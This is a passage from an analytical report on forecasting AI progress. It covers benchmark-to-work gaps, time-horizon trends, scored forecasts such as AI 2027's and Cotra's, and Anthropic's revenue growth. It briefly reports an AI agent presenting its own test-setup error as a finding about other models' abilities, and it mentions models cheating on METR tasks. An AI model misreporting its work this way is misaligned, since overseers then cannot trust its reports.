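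Knowing the chip supply does little to improve short-term forecasts of capability. Suppose training compute accounts for about half of the 14 points that Epoch AI's index gains in a year, in line with the estimates above. If growth in training compute then fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the index would gain roughly three fewer points a year, or about a point and a half fewer over six months, which is less than the error on a single model's score. Even a severe slowdown in chip supply would therefore barely change a six-month forecast of capability, though it would greatly affect how many people and companies could use AI at once.

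## How much of the gain reaches real work

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and an agreed way to score the result, but much paid work has neither. In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. In October, agents at OpenAI still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

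AI performance on real work may trail benchmark performance by a fixed amount of time, or it may also be improving more slowly, in which case the benchmark trend would become steadily more misleading.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents do at real work. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

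Success depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. That code should be fairly easy to test, since it has to return the right output quickly, so the low success rate doesn't fit well with the idea that AI is best at tasks that a program can check.

With differences this large, the average success rate can change just because people give agents different work. If a team split its tasks equally between these two types, its agents would succeed 52% of the time. If serving code made up 70% of the tasks, the same agents would succeed 41% of the time.

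This could have pushed OpenAI's figures either way, because researchers learn what agents are good at, which raises the success rate, but also hand over harder work as the models improve, which lowers it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often, which suggests that the models' real improvement was at least as large as the rise in success rates.

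In the September report, OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figure, by contrast, covers only unaided work, in which agents fail most two-to-four-hour tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true rates could be lower if many of those tasks had failed.

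Success on individual tasks is also weak evidence of how much more research gets done. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more computing power, so, as eWeek points out, the agents' contribution is hard to isolate.

The agents are expensive, too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a customer working the same way might have to.

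### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do entire jobs for a client. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. People compare each result with a professional's work on the same project, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In almost half of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in over a third, the files were incomplete or malformed.

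Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The gain is one of the largest measured on work that people had paid for. A client would still have to check every project, because even the best model fails most of them.

Epoch AI set a harder test using its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models 11 tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task.

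Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met mainly the easier requirements.

Some of the mistakes were errors of judgement rather than skill. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from but still produced a cluttered chart. Someone who knows the work has to find both kinds of mistake before anyone can use the result.

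In November, Hong repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and again none met the standard. This seems to conflict with Fable 5.2's success on 41% of freelance projects, but the samples differ greatly in size. A model that fails 11 out of 11 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 24% on such work, so Astra's failures at Epoch AI are compatible with its 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Freelance projects may also be easier to hand over, because the client already has to explain the job to a stranger.

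Epoch AI's test will be a poor guide to the pace of progress if its tasks keep changing. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping each task once AI can do it keeps the scores low however fast the models improve. The same generation of models can improve quickly on other tests. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that within six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of their runs at its base difficulty.

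### Tasks that call for judgement

For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested some of the judgement that AI research requires. Models had to design AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's article, reports that METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This seems to conflict with METR's researchers finding none of the designs useful, but both can be true if the bar is lower than the standard for a design that METR would use. If so, the models' designs have improved noticeably in a year but are not yet of practical value.

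These ratings can't be converted into a growth rate because nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that are difficult to check to remain hard to establish.

Anthropic's test of how well models judge research proposals has the same problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used only 92 pairs of proposals, on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and almost every model was within two standard deviations of guessing. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test could miss a good deal of progress.

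Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance at choosing between research proposals, even though they were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with human researchers, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

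### People working with AI

Most people use AI as a helper, so a model can be valuable without finishing any job alone. This value has been hard to measure. METR's first trial found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues judged its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

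The main reason was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected the largest benefit were the most likely to stay away, so the trial probably underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't measure working time reliably when a developer ran several agents at once. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the newer models seemed to speed developers up, but it didn't settle on a figure.

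Surveys avoid the refusal problem but depend on people's own estimates. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4-fold and twofold. METR doubts that the effect is this large. People also take on different tasks once they have AI, which makes it easy to overstate the benefit. A chart that takes one hour to build with AI and would have taken ten by hand appears to save nine hours, but if it was worth only two hours of the person's time, the real gain was one hour.

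METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a design that avoids both problems. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI, and gave everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

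This is a large gain for two models that Anthropic released about four months apart, and it shows that people can turn a better model into faster work. But the task suits AI well, since anyone can check the result by timing the script, and it is only one part of a researcher's job. If such tasks take up 30% of the week, doing them 1.8 times as fast saves about 13% of the week.

Better models don't always help the people who use them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that in some of METR's earlier work, people with AI did worse than people without it. The benefit depends on whether people use AI in the right places, so it may come later than the models.

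Some evidence suggests that AI assistance is already speeding up work across a whole organisation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This would be an important case of benchmark gains reaching real work, in this instance the development of AI models. However, METR measured the acceleration mainly on tasks with clear answers, where benchmarks already show progress.

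### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam argues that time horizons inferred from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares two estimates of the 80% horizon, one converted from a model's score on Epoch AI's index to a METR time horizon and the other based on data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times the workplace estimate for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google.

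Naam also compares the internal figures with the best model from any company on 1 September 2026. He puts that model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The 33-fold figure measures the gap better than the 133-fold figure, which compares tasks done with one set of models to the benchmark results of a stronger set. The 133-fold figure also relies on a high estimate of the frontier, Naam's 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Extending METR's measurements gives the best models of late 2026 an 80% horizon of roughly one working day, less than a third as long.

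One of three objections Naam addresses in an addendum is that Epoch AI's index may not be the right measure. A small error in the conversion can't explain the whole gap, because 33-fold is five doublings, or about 25 points on the index at the original rate of five points per doubling. Naam also finds gaps of 111-fold and 114-fold when he compares his argument with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, although these show errors in a forecast rather than in a benchmark.

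The gap is still large under a different measure, but it may be closer to tenfold than to 33-fold. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol directly and counted cheating as failure, it found a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. The 80% horizon would be about two to three hours if it is four to six times shorter, as in METR's earlier results. That is 9 to 14 times OpenAI's internal figure, a comparison that assumes OpenAI's employees were using models about as strong as Sol.

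Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain the 33-fold gap, which was measured using only OpenAI's models, but it could mean that AI is more useful at Anthropic than Naam's data suggest. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less detail than OpenAI, and he criticises its redactions to METR's report. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough comparison. If success on it depends on ability in the same way as success on METR's software tasks, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra corresponds to a time horizon about three times as long. That is a substantial lead, but Fable 5.2 is also the newer model.

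The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. Employees sometimes ask for things that no agent could deliver, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. The table shows this effect for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of four hours on feasible tasks and a curve of steepness β = 1.

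| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3 h 12 min | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2 h 48 min | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2 h 24 min | none |

If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by three quarters, while the 50% horizon falls by less than a third. Impossible requests are arguably part of the messiness that Naam says benchmarks leave out, and an employer has to deal with them. But a person would fail at them too, so these failures don't show that AI is worse than an employee.

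The two estimates may also measure human time differently. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code. If OpenAI's estimates are for employees who already know its systems, this suggests that a task estimated at 12 minutes could take a contractor between one and three and a half hours. This difference and a modest share of impossible tasks could together account for most or all of the 33-fold gap.

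### A fixed lag or slower growth

If the gap stays at 33-fold, real work is about five doublings behind benchmarks, or about 22 months at METR's pace of 4.3 months per doubling. METR's older results suggest a similar lag. OpenAI's o3 had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes on METR's original tasks in April 2025, and 18 months later the internal figure was still only about 12 minutes.

Naam thinks the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a very short period for this comparison, because the trend predicts only about one doubling in that time. In the imaginary example above, an increase in the share of impossible tasks from 10% to 15% would completely hide that doubling. A shift towards harder types of work could do the same.

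OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks cover a longer period and are less sensitive to impossible tasks. Converting them to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, makes them comparable with METR's trend. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success at a given task length by about 1.87. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would double 1.63 times in the seven months from March to October, raising the odds from 0.30 to 0.83 and the success rate from 23% to 45%.

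The table repeats this calculation for the Remote Labor Index and for other doubling times, including the 3.6 months implied by the fastest popular reading of METR's chart.

| Assumed doubling time | OpenAI tasks, October 2026 | Remote Labor Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | 20% |
| 4.3 months | 45% | 15% |
| 8 months | 34% | 7% |
| 12 months | 30% | 5% |
| Actual result | 46% | 41% |

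OpenAI's result almost exactly matches METR's trend since 2023, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen much faster than that trend. Neither fits a doubling time of eight months or longer. For well-defined tasks, this suggests that AI performance on real work lags behind benchmark performance by a fixed time rather than growing more slowly, and on freelance work it may even be catching up.

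This comparison assumes that success rises with ability as steeply on real work as on METR's tasks. The true curve is probably flatter, because success on real work depends heavily on the type of task. Each doubling would then raise success by less, and the actual gains would imply even faster growth. The starting rate on the Remote Labor Index is also uncertain, since it comes from six successful projects out of 240. But even if the true rate was 5%, a doubling time of 4.3 months would raise it only to about 26%.

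A more serious problem is that developers now publish their scores on the Remote Labor Index, which gives them a reason to train for that kind of project. Scores on the index could then rise faster than general ability at freelance work, as can happen with any benchmark. OpenAI's internal tasks are harder to train for directly, but the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

The case for a fixed lag is weaker for work that needs high reliability. The only evidence on how fast AI is improving at such work is Naam's 80% figures, which suggest a slower pace but are uncertain. Tests of judgement have too few tasks or too coarse a scale to show any growth rate. Epoch AI similarly warned that the faster progress it found since 2024 may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

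OpenAI's next figures could help settle the question for well-defined research work. Its agents should complete about 67% of two-to-four-hour tasks by April 2027 if their horizon keeps to METR's 4.3-month doubling time, and about 54% if it now doubles only once a year.

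## How well short-term forecasts have done

A forecast can be scored only if it names a quantity and a date. A few forecasters have put such numbers on record, mostly for dates 3 to 18 months ahead. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described the coming years of AI progress in unusual detail. In a poll late that year, METR staff forecast the time horizon at the end of 2026, and Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the same quantity in January 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research forecast how much AI would speed up its own development.

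| Made | Forecast | Range | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025 | none | 74.5% | too high |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025 | none | about $20 billion | slightly low |
| Late 2025 | METR staff: 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 68% chance of over 16 hours, 29% of over 32 | about 40 hours | too low |
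| January 2026 | Cotra: 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 15–40 hours | about 40 hours | too low |
| January 2026 | Cotra: 169 on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2026 | none | 174 | slightly low |
| March 2026 | Cotra: 50% horizon of over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | none | about 40 hours by September | probably too high |
| For 2026 | Greenblatt: speed-up from AI | 1.15–1.3 times | about 1.7 times | too low |
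| August 2026 | AI Futures Project's model: speed-up from AI of at least 1.7 times by November | under 4% chance | about 1.7 times | too low |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI's trend line: 168 in mid-November | 164.5–174.1 | 174 | low, but within range |

### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the true value, which would be about 80% if the ranges were well calibrated.

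| End of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

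On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the forecasters' ranges contained the actual result, so these forecasters judged their own uncertainty well. The evidence is limited, because only 130 to 150 of the 421 participants gave usable ranges for each benchmark and all five results come from the same year.

They did much worse on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The three companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even tripling that, which is the top of the range of growth rates many respondents used, gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

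A single new model also strongly influenced the benchmark forecasts. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate over the twelve-month forecast period than the others.

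The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. It has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The 48% success rate is hard to interpret, because bold predictions should fail more often than safe ones, and a grade of "wrong" doesn't show how far off the prediction was.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

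*AI 2027* forecast faster progress for its first year than actually occurred. It forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

People disagreed at the time about how far reality lagged behind the AI 2027 scenario. wingspan (2025), in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, judged in July that agents were late, and Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, mostly agreed. Lifland explained that "mid 2025" was meant as the end of August, which he had never made clear. A later post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that everything predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September, and called the scenario substantially vindicated. But the scenario was only five months old in August, so a one-month delay means progress was about a sixth slower than predicted.

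For 2025 as a whole, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The result for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

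Kokotajlo and colleagues also never meant the scenario as a middle estimate. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. So some shortfall was to be expected.

The group's forecasts have since changed considerably. In the table, an automated coder is AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

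| Update | Actual pace compared with *AI 2027* | Change in forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 65% | dates had moved later during 2025 |
| April 2026 | about 65% | automated coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | speed-up from AI five months ahead | superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029 |

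AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's data. Time Horizon 1.1 showed a faster trend, and new models continued it, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement, since the trend in horizons can't show what horizon an automated coder needs.

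The August update suggests caution when different methods agree. The group used time horizons, the amount AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue to make three separate estimates of when an automated coder would arrive. The estimates were close, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic differed sharply from what the model had predicted. The same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views.

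The November forecast concerns 2027, so it will be scored soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra had a good record when she made her forecast, having come third in the 2025 survey. On 14 January 2026, the longest published time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, they would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

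Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Her median forecast implied 2.3 doublings over the whole year, and this one release apparently accounted for 1.3 of them.

The 12-hour estimate was so uncertain that Cotra did not take it literally. She was more impressed by the results behind it. METR's collection had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

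Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that as of late November, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. Faisal also reports that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra's January median was therefore too low, but 40 hours is at the edge of her range.

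Cotra may have overcorrected. 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above her January figure and 1.3 below her March one. But GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and another doubling by the end of December would bring the best models to about 80 hours, so her March guess could still prove nearly right. METR may not be able to settle this, because its November tasks differ from those she had in mind.

METR's staff had made a similar error. When they answered the poll, the best published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and their answers imply a median of a little over 20 hours for the end of 2026. A commenter objected that this was far above trend, since it required almost three doublings in about 13 months. Reaching 40 hours took almost four doublings. The sample was small, with 12 people answering the question about 16 hours and 10 the question about 32 hours, but they knew the test better than anyone.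 They also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable number by the end of 2026.

Cotra's forecast for Epoch AI's index was closer. The top score at the time was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she forecast 169, in line with that trend. The record in November was 174, or about 171 without the apparent effect of Epoch AI's change of method. She was less accurate with a list of things that AI probably still couldn't do by the end of 2026. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. GPT-6 Astra's proofs about gaps between primes suggest that AI had reached that standard by September.

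### Forecasts of a change of pace

Forecasters have done worst when predicting whether progress would speed up. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would most likely take a trend-breaking breakthrough. By the following spring, his view had shifted the other way. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had been well above his expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was above them again.

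Even so, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert the November estimates that METR made for Anthropic into a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4% chance.

It is unclear whether these forecasts failed, because the outcome is uncertain. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of that, as METR guessed, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range.

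Mowshowitz argues that METR's result should have surprised nobody, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Outsiders who believed Anthropic's estimate would have forecast the result more accurately than those who discounted it, even though companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress.

### Projecting forward from 12 hours

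The table shows the effect of an uncertain growth rate by applying three of the proposed doubling times to the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Months ahead | Doubling in 7 months | 4.3 months | 3.6 months | Fastest ÷ slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 hours | 19 hours | 21 hours | 1.3 |
| 6 | 22 hours | 32 hours | 38 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 | 39 hours | 83 hours | 121 hours | 3.1 |
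| 18 | 71 hours | 218 hours | 384 hours | 5.4 |
| 24 | 129 hours | 575 hours | 1,219 hours | 9.4 |

Three months ahead, the choice of doubling time hardly matters, because the resulting forecasts of 16 and 21 hours differ by less than METR's measurement error. A year ahead, the forecasts are one working week and three. Two years ahead, they are three weeks and more than seven months of full-time work.

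Uncertainty about the starting point also adds error to a forecast. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range that stays 12-fold under any fixed doubling time. One year ahead, the range becomes 17 to 217 hours with a 7-month doubling time and 53 to 665 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time. Combining the lowest start with the slowest growth and the highest start with the fastest gives a 38-fold range, although both errors are unlikely to be that large at once.

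Disagreement about growth rates takes about 27 months to produce a 12-fold range in forecasts, as wide as the uncertainty in the current horizon. Until then, uncertainty about how good AI already is adds more to the error than uncertainty about how fast it is improving. If METR could measure the current horizon to within a factor of two either way, growth rates would become the larger source of error after about 15 months. For forecasts of up to a year, better measurement of today's models would therefore help more than a better theory of progress.

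This projection can be checked against only one later result, the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. With a 4.3-month doubling time, 12 hours in early February becomes about 40 hours by September, which matches that figure. But the same calculation gives only 24 hours if it starts from the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 on private tasks alone, so the close match may be partly luck.

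### Trend lines against experts

Forecasts from trend lines also depend on expert judgement, because someone has to choose the line. In January 2026, a forecaster using METR's original tasks could choose from three doubling times. Extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026, they gave the following horizons.

| Trend fitted to models released | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
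|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was close to the middle trend line and more accurate than the long-run trend. All three lines missed the reported 40 hours by a factor of at least 1.5. Her expertise helped her see that the long-run trend was probably too slow, but her forecast departed from it only slightly.

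Experts who forecast a departure from a trend have tended to be wrong. Many of the survey's respondents underestimated scores on Cybench because it looked hard or because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Extending past results would have given them better forecasts. Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey considered which FrontierMath problems AI should be able to solve and expected a score above 50% by the end of 2025, but the result was 40.7%. The predicted return to seven-month doublings has not happened either.

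Extrapolating a trend gives wrong forecasts when the trend changes. For example, the *Think Fast* projection of about 7 minutes by 2028 for answers without written reasoning was out of date within five months. Forecasts should also stay within the range of scores a test allows, but some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum of about 1.8.

The forecasts are easier to compare when their errors are converted into time. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon was about three months behind actual progress, and the METR staff's was about four months behind. Her forecast for Epoch AI's index was two to four months behind. Progress from April to December 2025 was 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, so its forecast was about three months ahead. Forecasts of general capability roughly a year out have thus mostly been two to four months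 too slow or too fast.

For forecasts up to about six months ahead, a straight line through Epoch AI's index is hard to beat. Growth rates have little time to diverge, and the line doesn't shift sharply with each release, as forecasters' predictions did after o3 and Claude Opus 4.6. At about a year, the best experts and the trend lines have been similarly accurate, largely because the experts started from the lines. Beyond 18 months, too few forecasts of these measures have been scored to favour either, and plausible growth rates already produce forecasts that differ by more than a factor of five.

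## What an investment thesis needs besides fast progress

An investor who correctly expects AI to keep improving quickly can still lose money. Five things have to happen for the investment to pay off.

1. Models improve on schedule.
2. Customers can use the improvement in their work.
3. Customers pay more because of it.
4. The company the investor owns keeps some of that money as profit.
5. The share price did not already include all of this.

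If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole thesis has a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵). At 90% a step, the chance is 59%. Trend lines help mainly with predicting when better models will arrive, and forecasts made about a year ahead have mostly been off by two to four months. The rest of the thesis depends on customers, competitors, regulators and other investors.

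### Revenue growth since early 2026

Revenue is good evidence that customers find better models useful. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He estimated that the leading companies' revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that growth came from Anthropic, whose revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that there was enough computing power to sustain that rate. He wondered whether Anthropic would return to its longer-run growth of about 10-fold a year or slow to OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold.

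Anthropic's accounts give a provisional answer. The company filed them in October 2026 as part of its S-1, the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The table combines the quarterly figures from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) with the nine-month total of $33.2 billion from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

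| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the period before | Equivalent growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | – | – |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.5-fold | 37-fold |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5-fold | 4.6-fold |
| October 2026 (run rate) | $81 billion a year | 14% in a month | 4.9-fold |

Revenue in the third quarter was twelve times as high as a year earlier. But it has recently been growing just under fivefold a year, much closer to OpenAI's earlier rate than to tenfold.

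Progress in Anthropic's models did not slow in the same way. METR estimated that they had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak quarter mostly to competition. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Claude Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. A company's sales depend on how good its models are compared with its rivals', which an industry-wide trend line can't show.

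Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Growth in October was 14%, close to the summer average of 13.6% a month, so there is no clear sign of a recovery yet.

The October figure is a run rate, an estimate of what a year's revenue would be at the current level. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, so one unusually busy month has a large effect. Ehsan notes that the third quarter's revenue, annualised, is only about $68 billion. Two months of growth at the summer's rate would be enough to explain the gap, so the run rate doesn't look inflated. But no outsider has verified the figure, and Anthropic warns investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

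Some investors expect far more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, predicts that the leading laboratories' combined run rate will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026). The table shows how much of that $1 trillion Anthropic would contribute if its run rate grew at different rates from $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

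| Growth in a year | Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | $180 billion |
| 3.5-fold (OpenAI's earlier rate) | $350 billion |
| 4.9-fold (October's pace) | $510 billion |

If Anthropic kept growing at October's pace, it alone would reach about half a trillion dollars, so the prediction of a trillion isn't absurd. But that pace would have to continue for another 14 months, though Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and the other laboratories together would have to earn as much as Anthropic.

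### Which companies keep the money

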